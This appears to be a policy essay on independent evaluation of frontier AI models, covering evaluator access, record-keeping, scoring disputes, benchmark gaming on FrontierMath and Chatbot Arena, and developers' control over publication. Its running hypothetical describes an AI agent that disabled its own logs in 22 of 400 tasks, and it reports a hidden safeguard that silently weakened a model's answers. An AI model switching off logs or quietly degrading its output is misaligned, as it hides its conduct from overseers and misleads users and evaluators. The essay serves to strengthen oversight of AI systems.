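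Fable 5's other safeguards were visible to users. If someone asked for risky help with hacking or biology, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user got a notice. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that Anthropic's launch post described those safeguards but left out the hidden one.

Researchers and developers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model for research in such an underhand way. The critics Goldman quotes were mainly worried about their own work and Anthropic's power over competitors, but the safeguard also made test results harder to interpret. Anyone who tested the public version on AI research tasks could have recorded a low score without knowing whether the model was incapable or Anthropic had held it back. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect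 about 0.03% of traffic, but the share could be much higher in an evaluation made up entirely of the requests most likely to trigger it.

Anthropic reversed the policy the next day and apologised, saying that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its fuller explanation. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it takes longer to make one robust, and that a hidden safeguard could be narrower and ready sooner. It promised that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 and that developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal.

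This fixed the worst of the measurement problem, because evaluators can now count the blocked tasks separately. To find out how Fable 5 would have done on those tasks, they still need a version without the safeguard. Anthropic had disclosed that the safeguard existed, but readers could not use the disclosure because nobody outside the company could tell which answers the safeguard had weakened.

### Levels of access

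The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires its signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., January 2026) proposes three access levels to make this requirement more specific. In the paper's reading, each level corresponds to one of the standards the Code mentions.

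| | AL1: "best practice" | AL2: "the state of the art" | AL3: "more innovative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box: evaluators send requests and read the outputs, including the model's written reasoning. They also get versions saved during training and versions without safeguards. | Grey-box: evaluators can also train the model further on their own data and see the probability of each piece of output. | White-box: evaluators can also inspect and change the model's internal workings. |
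| Information | Basic facts about the training data, the model's standing instructions, its safeguards and the developer's own tests | Also detailed methods for the developer's tests, and the settings of the released product | Also full internal test reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
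| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in capability | A model whose release depends on the results |

Deeper access helps partly because evaluators don't have to wait for rare events. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator with black-box access would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator with grey-box access could calculate the answer's probability directly, but only if they had thought to look for that answer. With white-box access, evaluators can also look inside the model for signs of a hidden ability, or alter the model to see whether the ability appears.

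In a January paper, Charnock and colleagues wrote that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. The levels are their own interpretation, not EU rules. They based the levels on public information about current practice and acknowledge that the Code leaves room for disagreement. They knew of no case in which outside evaluators had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model.

Much testing has fallen short of AL1, at least in the time allowed. Outside evaluators had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that went wrong. They may also overestimate a danger because they don't have time to discover that a surprising result was a mistake.

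Working inside the developer has not always solved this. In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic and examined only some of the company's monitoring systems. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned for two, but OpenAI agreed to further visits to clear up questions and fill gaps. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to review, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, at a cost of roughly $400,000. Transluce's six weeks and Apollo's four months at OpenAI allowed much more time, though not necessarily more depth.

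### Access that a developer cannot refuse

The European Commission has much stronger powers than any evaluator a developer invites. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and a developer that fails to provide access faces a fine. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out what the Commission can ask for. The Commission adopted the regulation on July 20, 2026, and it entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

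The Commission can ask for a model's weights (the numbers produced by training), source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission's access may include "all levels of access granted to employees". The developer must meet the Commission's deadline and must not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

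Uuk, who works at the Future of Life Institute, identified two gaps in the draft, and both remain. Article 2, which deals with access, sets no minimum length for an evaluation and doesn't explicitly mention versions without safeguards. These gaps may not matter much if the Commission uses its powers fully, because the list of what it can request is open-ended and it conducts the evaluation itself. The larger limitation is that the Commission's powers don't extend to an evaluator working under contract, so Fenwick could not invoke them against Quillon.

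### Fixing the plan in advance

An evaluator without legal powers can at least record its intentions in an evaluation plan. If Fenwick had published its first draft, readers could have compared it with the final version and seen that Quillon had narrowed the question.

Evidence from medicine suggests that a plan is not enough by itself. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials, 89% of which favoured the sponsor. The share was 90% among trials with a publicly available protocol and 84% among those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There was no clear difference between trials with and without a public statistical analysis plan either. Only 50 of the trials lacked a public protocol, and heavily cited trials are not typical, so these results do not prove that plans are useless. But they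 are what one would expect if sponsors get most of their advantage from the design, because a trial that compares a drug with an underdosed rival can still follow its protocol exactly.

It therefore matters who wrote the plan. Only some medical journals required authors to describe the sponsor's role in designing a study, Medical Xpress reported in 2017, and TranspariMED (2017) noted that journals often failed to enforce the requirement. An AI evaluation plan should probably name its author and list each change the developer asked for, with the reason. The plan should also let evaluators pursue anything alarming they find during testing, as long as they record any departure from it.

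Even evaluators who write the whole plan may be unable to carry it out. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control over an evaluation's design from control over the computing power, data, funding and model access it depends on. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and the published joint tests of an international network of AI safety institutes. Evaluators who controlled only the design never had more than partial independence. In a 2025 joint test, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran any models itself. The paper is mostly about inequality between countries, but Fenwick would be in a similar position if its plan required six weeks and Quillon allowed nine days.

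### Access equal to the developer's own assessors

Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments proposes contract terms between developers and evaluators. Evaluators would get the same access to systems, documents and people as the developer's own staff who do similar risk assessments, or as its senior alignment researchers. The developer would have to grant further requests unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to explain to the evaluators. The contract would also set rules on conflicts of interest and on security, including what happens to the evaluators' notes. It would protect evaluators from legal action over testing within the agreed scope.

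Equal access is a useful standard because the developer has already decided what its own staff need to judge a risk. If Quillon's staff can read a model's reasoning and Fenwick can't, Quillon will find it hard to argue that the reasoning is irrelevant. The standard is weaker where the developer withholds information from its own assessors, or has none for the risk in question. Equal access for nine days is also less useful to Fenwick than to employees who have worked on the system for a year. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments run continuously. Where that isn't yet feasible, they suggest that evaluators stay until they have met agreed criteria, such as completing a set of tests, subject to a maximum length.

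Developers have serious objections to access this deep. An evaluator who can see output probabilities may be able to work out parts of a model's architecture. One who can test a version without safeguards could use it for a cyberattack, or lose the credentials to someone who would. Evaluators also work for several developers and may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. If they work in a developer's office, they will overhear things unrelated to their task. Hosting them takes time from engineers and security staff, and waiting for them to finish may delay a launch.

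Other industries manage similar risks. In American patent cases, experts review source code on the owner's secured computers and can't take copies away. The European Central Bank's inspectors work in lockable offices inside the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. AI developers can likewise keep a model's weights on their own servers and let evaluators work on the model through a controlled interface. They can also supply company laptops and limit each evaluator to the systems they need. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator under strict limits on later employment might leak less than the developer's own staff, who may be free to join a competitor. To reduce delay, evaluators can test intermediate versions of the model while training continues.

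These replies are fairly convincing on theft and leaks, but some of the safeguards give the developer new control. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers log what evaluators do, which would help to detect theft. The logs would also show Quillon exactly what Fenwick was testing, in time to adjust the model or prepare an explanation. To guard against this danger, the Commission's rules let it make a developer switch off any logging that could track the Commission's testing, where the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. A private evaluator is unlikely to get a developer to agree to that. As a compromise, someone other than the developer could hold the logs and open them only if there was reason to suspect misuse.

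### When the developer still says no

Some refusals will be justified, but a reader can't tell which. If Quillon withholds a file for security reasons, Fenwick can report the refusal, but it can't judge the reason without seeing the file. Charnock and colleagues accept that the two sides may disagree about whether a request is necessary, but their terms give nobody outside the developer the power to settle the disagreement.

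Before testing, Quillon and Fenwick could agree on a neutral panel of security and evaluation experts to judge disputes over access. Neither could dismiss the panel's members alone. The panel would look at the disputed material in confidence and decide whether Fenwick needed it and whether a safer form of access, such as viewing it on site, would be enough. It would have to decide within a day or two, because a developer can win a dispute over a nine-day test just by prolonging it. Without legal powers, the panel could not force Quillon to comply, but it could publish its view that a refusal was unreasonable, which would carry more weight than Fenwick's complaint.

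If an evaluator never gets the access it needs, it needs to be able to say that it can't reach a conclusion. Financial auditors who can't get enough evidence can issue a formal disclaimer of opinion. An AI evaluator could report "insufficient evidence" as its main finding. This would be better than adding a caveat, as METR did with o3, because readers often remember that a model passed and forget the qualifications.

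The evaluation plan could set the conditions for this finding in advance, so that Fenwick would not have to decide under pressure. It might require access to the launch version and the agent's reasoning, and at least 20 business days for testing. If Quillon did not provide all three, Fenwick could not issue a reassuring conclusion. Fenwick could still report a danger, because a confirmed problem is real even if poor access caused others to be missed. For example, the 22 tasks in which Quillon's agent disabled its logs would still count as evidence of danger, however little time Fenwick had.

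Developers might come to prefer a finding of "insufficient evidence". A company that expected a bad result could restrict access, blame its security rules and receive this finding instead. The finding would deter this only if customers and regulators treated it as a failure to show that the model was safe. They would have good reason to, because it leaves the chance that Quillon's model is dangerous at 20%, or somewhat higher if developers with something to hide are more likely to refuse access.

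## Control over evidence and scoring

Suppose Fenwick reports a danger, and six months later Quillon replies that a bug in Fenwick's software caused most of the bad results. If Fenwick still has its records, an outside expert could probably use them to determine in a few days whether Quillon is right. If the records are on Quillon's servers, or Fenwick had to delete them when the contract ended, readers have to choose between two unsupported accounts.

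### What an evaluator needs to keep

| Record | What an outsider could check with it |
|---|---|
| Prompts, including the model's standing instructions | Whether the agent knew that it had to leave the logs on |
| Full transcripts of every run | Whether the agent switched the logs off or the software crashed |
| Exact model version, settings and hosting service | Whether the results apply to the model on sale |
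| Failed and abandoned runs | Whether Fenwick left out inconvenient results |
| Scoring code and instructions to graders | Whether the same answers produce the same score again |
| Working notes | Why Fenwick made its judgement calls, and who disagreed |
| A dated log of changes | Whether Fenwick changed a rule before or after it saw the results |

Giving only a model's name is often not precise enough to record what was tested, because the name doesn't reveal limits set by the company hosting the model. Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026), in *IB²*, ran the same model through two hosting companies on 128 office tasks. It scored 26 through the first and 62 through the second. They later found that the first host rejected requests with more than four images, although the test needed up to thirteen, and that the second cut answers off at an eighth of the length it advertised.

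Old transcripts also let evaluators correct their own mistakes. Epoch AI, a research institute, runs FrontierMath, a benchmark (standard test) of very hard mathematics problems. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch found faults in two of the hardest problems. For one, the grading program was wrong, so Epoch re-graded the answers it had kept. The other problem itself contained an error, so the old answers were useless and Epoch had to run the stronger models again. An evaluator without transcripts has to run the model again after either kind of mistake, which may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn access or retired the model.

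If only the developer has the records, it can also search thousands of transcripts for the few that support its side, while the evaluator has to rely on memory. Redaction at least leaves the evidence with the evaluator, who may be able to show it to a regulator later, but deletion prevents this and can hide the evaluator's errors as well as the developer's.

### The financial auditor's file

Under *AS 1215*, auditors of companies listed in the United States must keep a file that someone else could check. The standard comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees these auditors. Congress created the PCAOB through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after Arthur Andersen had destroyed papers from its work for Enron. The PCAOB explains that the Act itself requires auditors to keep their records for at least seven years.

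The file must be detailed enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the work to understand what the team did, what it found and what it concluded. It must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. Auditors must include significant information that contradicts their opinion, and a team member who disagrees with the final conclusion should record the disagreement. Auditors who inspect a sample of documents should identify the documents, for instance by recording where they came from and how the team selected them. Under a similar rule for AI evaluators, the file could have shown that Quillon's staff chose the forty transcripts Fenwick read.

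Auditors must gather sufficient evidence before they release the report. They then have 14 days to assemble the final file, down from 45, according to an SEC notice. After that they can't delete anything, and any addition must carry the date, the preparer's name and the reason for adding it. If a gap in the file later suggests that the team skipped a step, the auditor needs persuasive evidence, not just an oral explanation, that the team did the work.

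The seven years normally start when the auditor lets the company use the report. If there is no report, they start when the auditor has substantially finished the fieldwork, or when the engagement ended if the auditor could not complete it. AI evaluators could adopt a similar rule. If a developer then used an approval right to block a report, the evidence would still exist for a court or regulator to request.

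The readers of these files include supervisors, inspectors and the next auditor, but not the public. Most private AI evaluators have no inspector, so Fenwick could keep a perfect file without anyone ever reading it.

### Secret and hazardous records

Most of the standard could apply to AI evaluation with little change. Fenwick could record dates and names, keep contradictory evidence, note disagreements and mark late additions without revealing any of Quillon's secrets.

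Leaving a complete file with the evaluator for seven years is harder to justify. Transcripts from a biology test may contain usable laboratory instructions, and those from a cyber test may contain a working attack on a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet. A small nonprofit is probably easier to break into than a large AI company, so Quillon would have good reason not to want this material on Fenwick's laptops. That is a reason to store the material carefully, but it doesn't justify giving Quillon the only copy.

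Fenwick and Quillon could divide the file. Fenwick would keep the task numbers, results, scoring code, change log and its own notes, with hazardous details removed. The original transcripts would go to a secure archive run by a third party, such as a government laboratory. Neither Fenwick nor Quillon could alter or delete the transcripts alone, and the archive would record who opened them and why.

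Before handing over the originals, Fenwick could calculate a hash of each file, which is a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if even one character does. If Fenwick kept the hashes, it could later prove that nobody had altered the transcripts. It could not use them to recover a deleted file or to show that Quillon had handed over everything in the first place.

Some passages may be too dangerous to keep. Two specialists could describe such a passage in general terms, record how they scored it, and log its destruction, but this would make the finding harder to check. Stenstrom and colleagues accepted a similar limitation when they withheld the name of one hosting company because its terms prohibited benchmarking. They kept the name in a signed private record and acknowledged that no third party could reproduce that result, even in principle.

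### Who decides the score

Full records let an outsider recalculate a score, but someone still has to decide what counts as passing, who or what grades the answers, which runs to leave out, and how to settle disputes.

Suppose Fenwick's evaluation plan had allowed Quillon's agent to pass only if it disabled its logs in no more than 2% of tasks. The agent disabled them in 22 of 400 tasks (5.5%), so it would fail. Quillon could ask to raise the limit to 6%, but anyone who had seen the plan would notice, so it would be easier to dispute the tasks.

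| Treatment of disputed tasks | Logs disabled | Rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenwick keeps all the tasks | 22 of 400 | 5.5% | Fail |
| Quillon strikes out 15 tasks, all of them bad results | 7 of 385 | 1.8% | Pass |
| Reviewers who can't see the results strike out 40 tasks | 20 of 360 | 5.6% | Fail |

Quillon may have been honest about all 15, because a broken task can cause a bad result. But a fault can also produce a good result, for example by keeping the logs from slowing the agent down, so that it had no reason to switch them off. Quillon's engineers had no reason to look for tasks like that. The last row assumes that 10% of all tasks are faulty, whatever their result. The reviewers then remove about 2 of the 22 bad results and 38 of the 378 good ones, and the rate barely changes.

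If nobody can establish whether the 15 tasks were faulty, Fenwick can report both extremes, 5.5% if they all count as bad results and 1.75% if they all count as good ones. The limit lies between these figures, so the verdict depends on how the disputed tasks are counted.

A grader may be a person, a computer program or another AI model. Even in mathematics, where answers are usually right or wrong, two automated graders can rank the same models differently, and safety tests leave more room for judgement. If Quillon supplies the grader, Quillon can decide whether an agent that cuts its logs to one line a day has "disabled" them.

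Excluding failed runs can also change a result. Stenstrom and colleagues found that doing so changed the ranking of the systems they tested. When Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4 on 48 very hard problems in July 2025, technical errors affected 8 of them. Epoch generally marked these as wrong, and Grok scored 2%, or one problem. Because Epoch published the number of errors, readers can work out that the score would have been at most 19% if Grok had solved all eight. xAI paid for the test, but Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and kept control of what it published.

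Marking failed runs as wrong is strict when a test measures ability, but it can be lenient when the test measures dangerous capabilities, because a model that crashes halfway through a cyberattack looks safer for not completing it.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A developer that owns a test can decide who else may use or check it. A developer that sees the test early can train its model on the questions, or favour training methods that happen to suit those questions. A developer that controls the scores can choose which results count. OpenAI owned much of FrontierMath and saw much of it early, but did not control the scores that Epoch published.

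According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the arrangement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch accepted that it should have been more open. In a comment on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

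OpenAI announced that o3 could score over 25%, while other models scored less than 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the figure but said that Epoch "can't vouch for it" before running its own test. Epoch later measured about 10% for the version that OpenAI released, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. OpenAI had used more computing power, possibly better tools and an earlier set of problems, and its own announcement included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, so the gap doesn't show that it cheated. But OpenAI chose the conditions for its headline result, and Epoch had no part in running that test.

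Later results give no clear evidence that early access to the problems helped. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro performed on problems whose solutions the company had and on problems whose solutions it did not have.

| | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch held them back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (290 problems) | 52% solved | 42% solved |
| Tier 4, the hardest (48 problems) | 25% solved | 55% solved |

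Neither difference is statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. The comparison can't rule out a modest advantage, because Epoch had held back only 53 solutions in the easier tiers and 20 in Tier 4. It is also a weaker check in the easier tiers, where OpenAI had all the questions and could have worked on them without the solutions, than in Tier 4, where Epoch held back both the questions and the solutions.

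Ownership of the problems may have done more harm than early access to them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. All scores rose, though Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the rankings stayed similar. Other evaluators might have found some of the errors sooner if Epoch had been free to show them the problems, but wider access would also have made a leak more likely.

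Epoch has since promised to tell contributors about funding and access before they take part, and its benchmark pages now disclose OpenAI's exclusive access. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, funded a newer set of unsolved problems, described on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page. Companies can pay to use the programs that check solutions, but Epoch has committed to offering uniform terms and no exclusive access. In another benchmark, based on problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, Epoch gives each model one attempt per problem with a fixed budget. It also links to any published transcripts and computer-checked proofs.

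### Meta's 27 private models on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into a score for each model. The models' developers had considerable power over which results the public saw, even though they did not own the test.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private models that Meta tested on Arena shortly before it released Llama 4. A developer could test many variants at once, see their scores privately and release the one that did best. As with Quillon's unpublished tests, readers could not tell how many attempts a developer had made before getting a good result.

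The highest of many scores tends to be too high, because it usually reflects some luck in the voting. To measure this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, wide enough that the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average. In the paper's simulation, where the variants also differed in quality, testing 20 of them raised the best score by about 50 points. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

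Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. It calculated that 50 private tests would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would disappear as new votes came in. It also objected that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. That is correct, but it supports the main argument, because the copies' scores differed only by luck, and a developer that picks the best of many scores benefits from that luck.

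Arena's point about new votes is stronger. If the released model's score depends mostly on votes cast after the developer chose it, the part due to luck disappears, and the remaining difference reflects what voters like. Arena also argued that helping developers find their best models is good, and that any developer could test privately, not just large ones. Willison thought Arena's first response missed the point because Arena hadn't addressed the scores that developers could leave unpublished.

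Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit how many private variants each developer could test. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows several private variants, and a developer can withdraw one before the test ends. Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it finishes the test and publishes the score. These rules should remove most of the luck from the scores, but readers still can't find out how many variants a developer tried.

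Private testing also gives developers an early look at the kinds of questions voters ask. Singh and colleagues raised their share of the prompts from 5.9% to 19.4% by running three variants instead of one. When they trained a model largely on Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions scored by an AI judge, so the experiment did not show how much a developer would gain on Arena itself.

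### A simulation of evaluator capture

Critics of paid evaluation also worry about evaluator capture, in which an evaluator becomes so dependent on developers' money that its results serve them instead of its readers. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a version of this in which six developers compete for customers over 40 monthly rounds. They pay the evaluator for each submission and can make several per round, with only the best score counting. Paying developers also learn early how new benchmarks weight different skills, and some get extra money for submissions from rich parent companies.

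Dave and colleagues ran the simulation 30 times with simple rules choosing the developers' strategies, and twice with language models choosing them. Paid submissions made the market slightly more concentrated in a few companies under the simple rules, but slightly less concentrated with language models. The researchers acknowledge that neither result is reliable. In both language-model runs, the average gap between benchmark scores and customer satisfaction widened by about 0.01, on a scale where scores are typically around 0.7. One developer, Apex, gained about 8 percentage points of market share, although it spent a slightly smaller share of its budget on safety.

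The wider gap is not very surprising, because picking the best of several attempts raises the score, while satisfaction in the simulation depends on what the model can actually do. Dave and colleagues also chose settings that would make the effect easier to see, including early information strong enough to stand out from random variation and no delay in publishing scores. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a forecast. It also doesn't cover a case like FrontierMath, because every simulated developer could pay for submissions on the same terms, whereas OpenAI's access was exclusive.

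In the same paper's main experiment, keeping benchmarks private narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks but widened it on the other three. The private versions of those three gave more credit for skills that developers had already built elsewhere. Hiding the questions therefore may not help if the hidden test measures something slightly different from what its name suggests.

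### Rules for changing a score

Evaluators can make it hard to choose changes for their effect on the score, but they can't ban changes once someone has seen the results. Such a ban would have left errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems.

Before testing starts, an evaluation plan can say what counts as a faulty task and name the person who will judge disputes. That person should not see whether the model passed. Stenstrom and colleagues followed this principle when deciding what to do about failed or disputed responses, and fixed their test plan with a hash beforehand. None of the 18 other benchmarks they examined specified this procedure. Outsiders can adopt it, but they can't fully check how well the team applied it because the test questions remain secret.

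Evaluators should also look for the same fault in every task and apply each correction to every model it affects. Epoch came close to this in January 2026, when it re-ran the problem whose wording had been faulty, but only for models that had scored over 10%. This saved money but meant weaker models could not gain from the correction. Epoch's changelog gives the date, the reason and the cut-off, so readers can judge the compromise. A report on a single model should also print the original score beside the revised one.

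Some disputes are about what a correct answer means. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one FrontierMath problem, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch counted the solution and disclosed the shortcut. For its unsolved problems, Epoch listed such complications in advance, including overlooked earlier results and heavy use of ordinary computing power, so that it could not invent them after a model succeeded.

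Quillon's engineers know their own system and will sometimes be right that a task is broken. Fenwick could show them the tasks and invite objections before the test. Quillon could still report a fault it found afterwards, but someone who had not seen the results would decide whether the report was valid, and Fenwick would check all 400 tasks for the same fault.

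## Control over when and what the evaluator publishes

Even if Fenwick controls its score, Quillon can decide what the public reads and when. In the original example, Quillon used its approval right to cut the paragraph about the struck-out tasks, and released the rest two weeks after launch. A contract can also give a developer much milder powers, the mildest of which usually improve a report.

### From notice to a ban

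The table ranks six powers by how far they let a developer shape what readers believe, starting with the weakest.

| Power | What the developer can do | What a published report contains | What silence may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Read the report shortly before it comes out | The evaluator's full findings | The evaluator hasn't finished, or decided not to publish |
| Factual comment | Point out errors, which the evaluator may or may not correct | The full findings, probably with fewer mistakes | The same |
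| Redaction on listed grounds | Remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data | The evaluator's conclusions and part of the evidence | The same |
| Delay | Postpone publication | The full findings, perhaps on a model already in use | The developer may be holding a finished report |
| Approval of the whole report | Stop or cut any part | Whatever the developer was willing to release | A bad result, a secret, or no test at all |
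| Ban on publication | Keep everything private | Nothing, because there is no report | Anything |

The order isn't rigid. A ten-day delay does less harm than a broad redaction right, and a delay with no end date has the same effect as a ban. Redaction rights vary the most. If Quillon could remove only customer data, it could not have cut the paragraph about the struck-out tasks. Almost everything an evaluator learns inside a developer is non-public, so a right to remove any non-public information would have let Quillon cut that paragraph and most of the others.

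Giving companies notice and a chance to comment before publication mostly helps. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with several AI companies, METR gave the companies a notice period and made minor edits to improve accuracy or add information. But an evaluator that hopes to be invited back may hold back without being asked. METR acknowledged that it had set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and had tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly support and that had little bearing on its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and an evaluator with no relationships to protect might have dropped the same claims. Still, no publication clause would prevent this kind of restraint, and readers know about it in this case only because METR disclosed it.

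A missing report is hardest to interpret when developers can block whole reports. Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 new models are dangerous, and that 80% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones fail a test. If evaluators test every model once, 160 dangerous models and 40 safe ones fail. The first three rows below assume that developers block every unfavourable report.

| Situation | Models without a report | Dangerous models among them | Chance of danger |
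|---|---|---|---|
| Readers know that evaluators tested every model | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| The same, but developers also block a quarter of favourable reports to protect secrets | 400 | 170 | 43% |
| Evaluators tested half the models, and readers don't know which half | 600 | 180 | 30% |
| Contracts ban all reports | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

The third row assumes that the untested models are no more dangerous than the tested ones. A developer can hide a bad result more easily when missing reports could have innocent explanations, such as other companies withholding theirs to protect genuine secrets. Evaluators could make this much harder if their contracts let them announce that a report was due and, later, that the developer had blocked it. METR's pilot did roughly the opposite by offering companies a "silent exit option", which apparently let them withdraw without METR telling anyone. This may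 have been a reasonable concession to get companies to take part in a first attempt, but it meant that readers could infer nothing from a company's absence.

Developers do allow evaluators to publish criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated AI research, and wrote that it did not "adequately support" its conclusion. METR thought a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. Reviews like this one are good evidence that Anthropic will tolerate criticism of its reasoning, but weaker evidence about how it would treat a finding that one of its models was too dangerous to release.

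### Reports that arrive after release

If the report comes out before launch, Quillon could repair the agent or postpone its release, and customers could wait. Two weeks after launch, the same report can still help customers decide whether to stop using the agent and help a regulator judge whether Quillon took reasonable care, but it comes too late for anyone who needed their missing logs during those two weeks. If Quillon had published the model's weights, nobody could recall the copies.

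The developer can learn the results before the public does. METR gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on August 1, 2025, and published its evaluation on August 7, the day OpenAI launched the model. OpenAI therefore had six days to act on METR's findings before the public could read them.

For risks inside the company, launch is the wrong deadline for publication. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public knows only about the previous generation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The public learned this on November 5, almost four months later, when it was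 no longer an early warning. Most of that time went on METR's investigation, so the delay doesn't show that Anthropic held the review back.

Evaluators can avoid publication terms by testing a model that anyone can use. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, three of which had no company involvement. Those three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR needed no one's permission to publish the results, but it had to wait until the models were released.

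### The October 2026 dispute

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators freedom to publish when they committed to embedded evaluation in September 2026. Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. On October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication in private talks with evaluators. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

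The companies feared that embedded staff would pass secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both measures deal with what evaluators might pass on privately, so neither would require control over a report. Another person who knew about past dealings told Reuters that publication was also contentious because what a company considers crucial intellectual property can be the same information that outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

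Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, according to one of the sources. Stan also mentions a contract seen by Reuters that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. Some labs apparently already use it.

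Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, findings and publication, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed secret details, and evaluators could tell readers when the cuts were large. Reuters relied on a few anonymous people who may have had a stake in the talks, but the companies' replies confirm part of its account, namely that Anthropic had a right to approve some evaluators' reports and that OpenAI made redactions.

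Anthropic's reason for the approval right doesn't justify it. A firm that is new to Anthropic's models may well misread a result, but Anthropic could fix that by commenting on a draft and letting the firm decide what to change. The approval right also lets Anthropic withhold approval over results that the firm has read correctly. Accenture, which Anthropic hired in September, would presumably fall under these stricter terms, and Accenture's readers need to know whether they applied.

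METR set out its position the next day in *Our approach to working with AI companies*. METR wants the right to disclose whether a company has used its redaction rights and whether any finding depends significantly on what the company removed. It doesn't demand that companies give up redaction.

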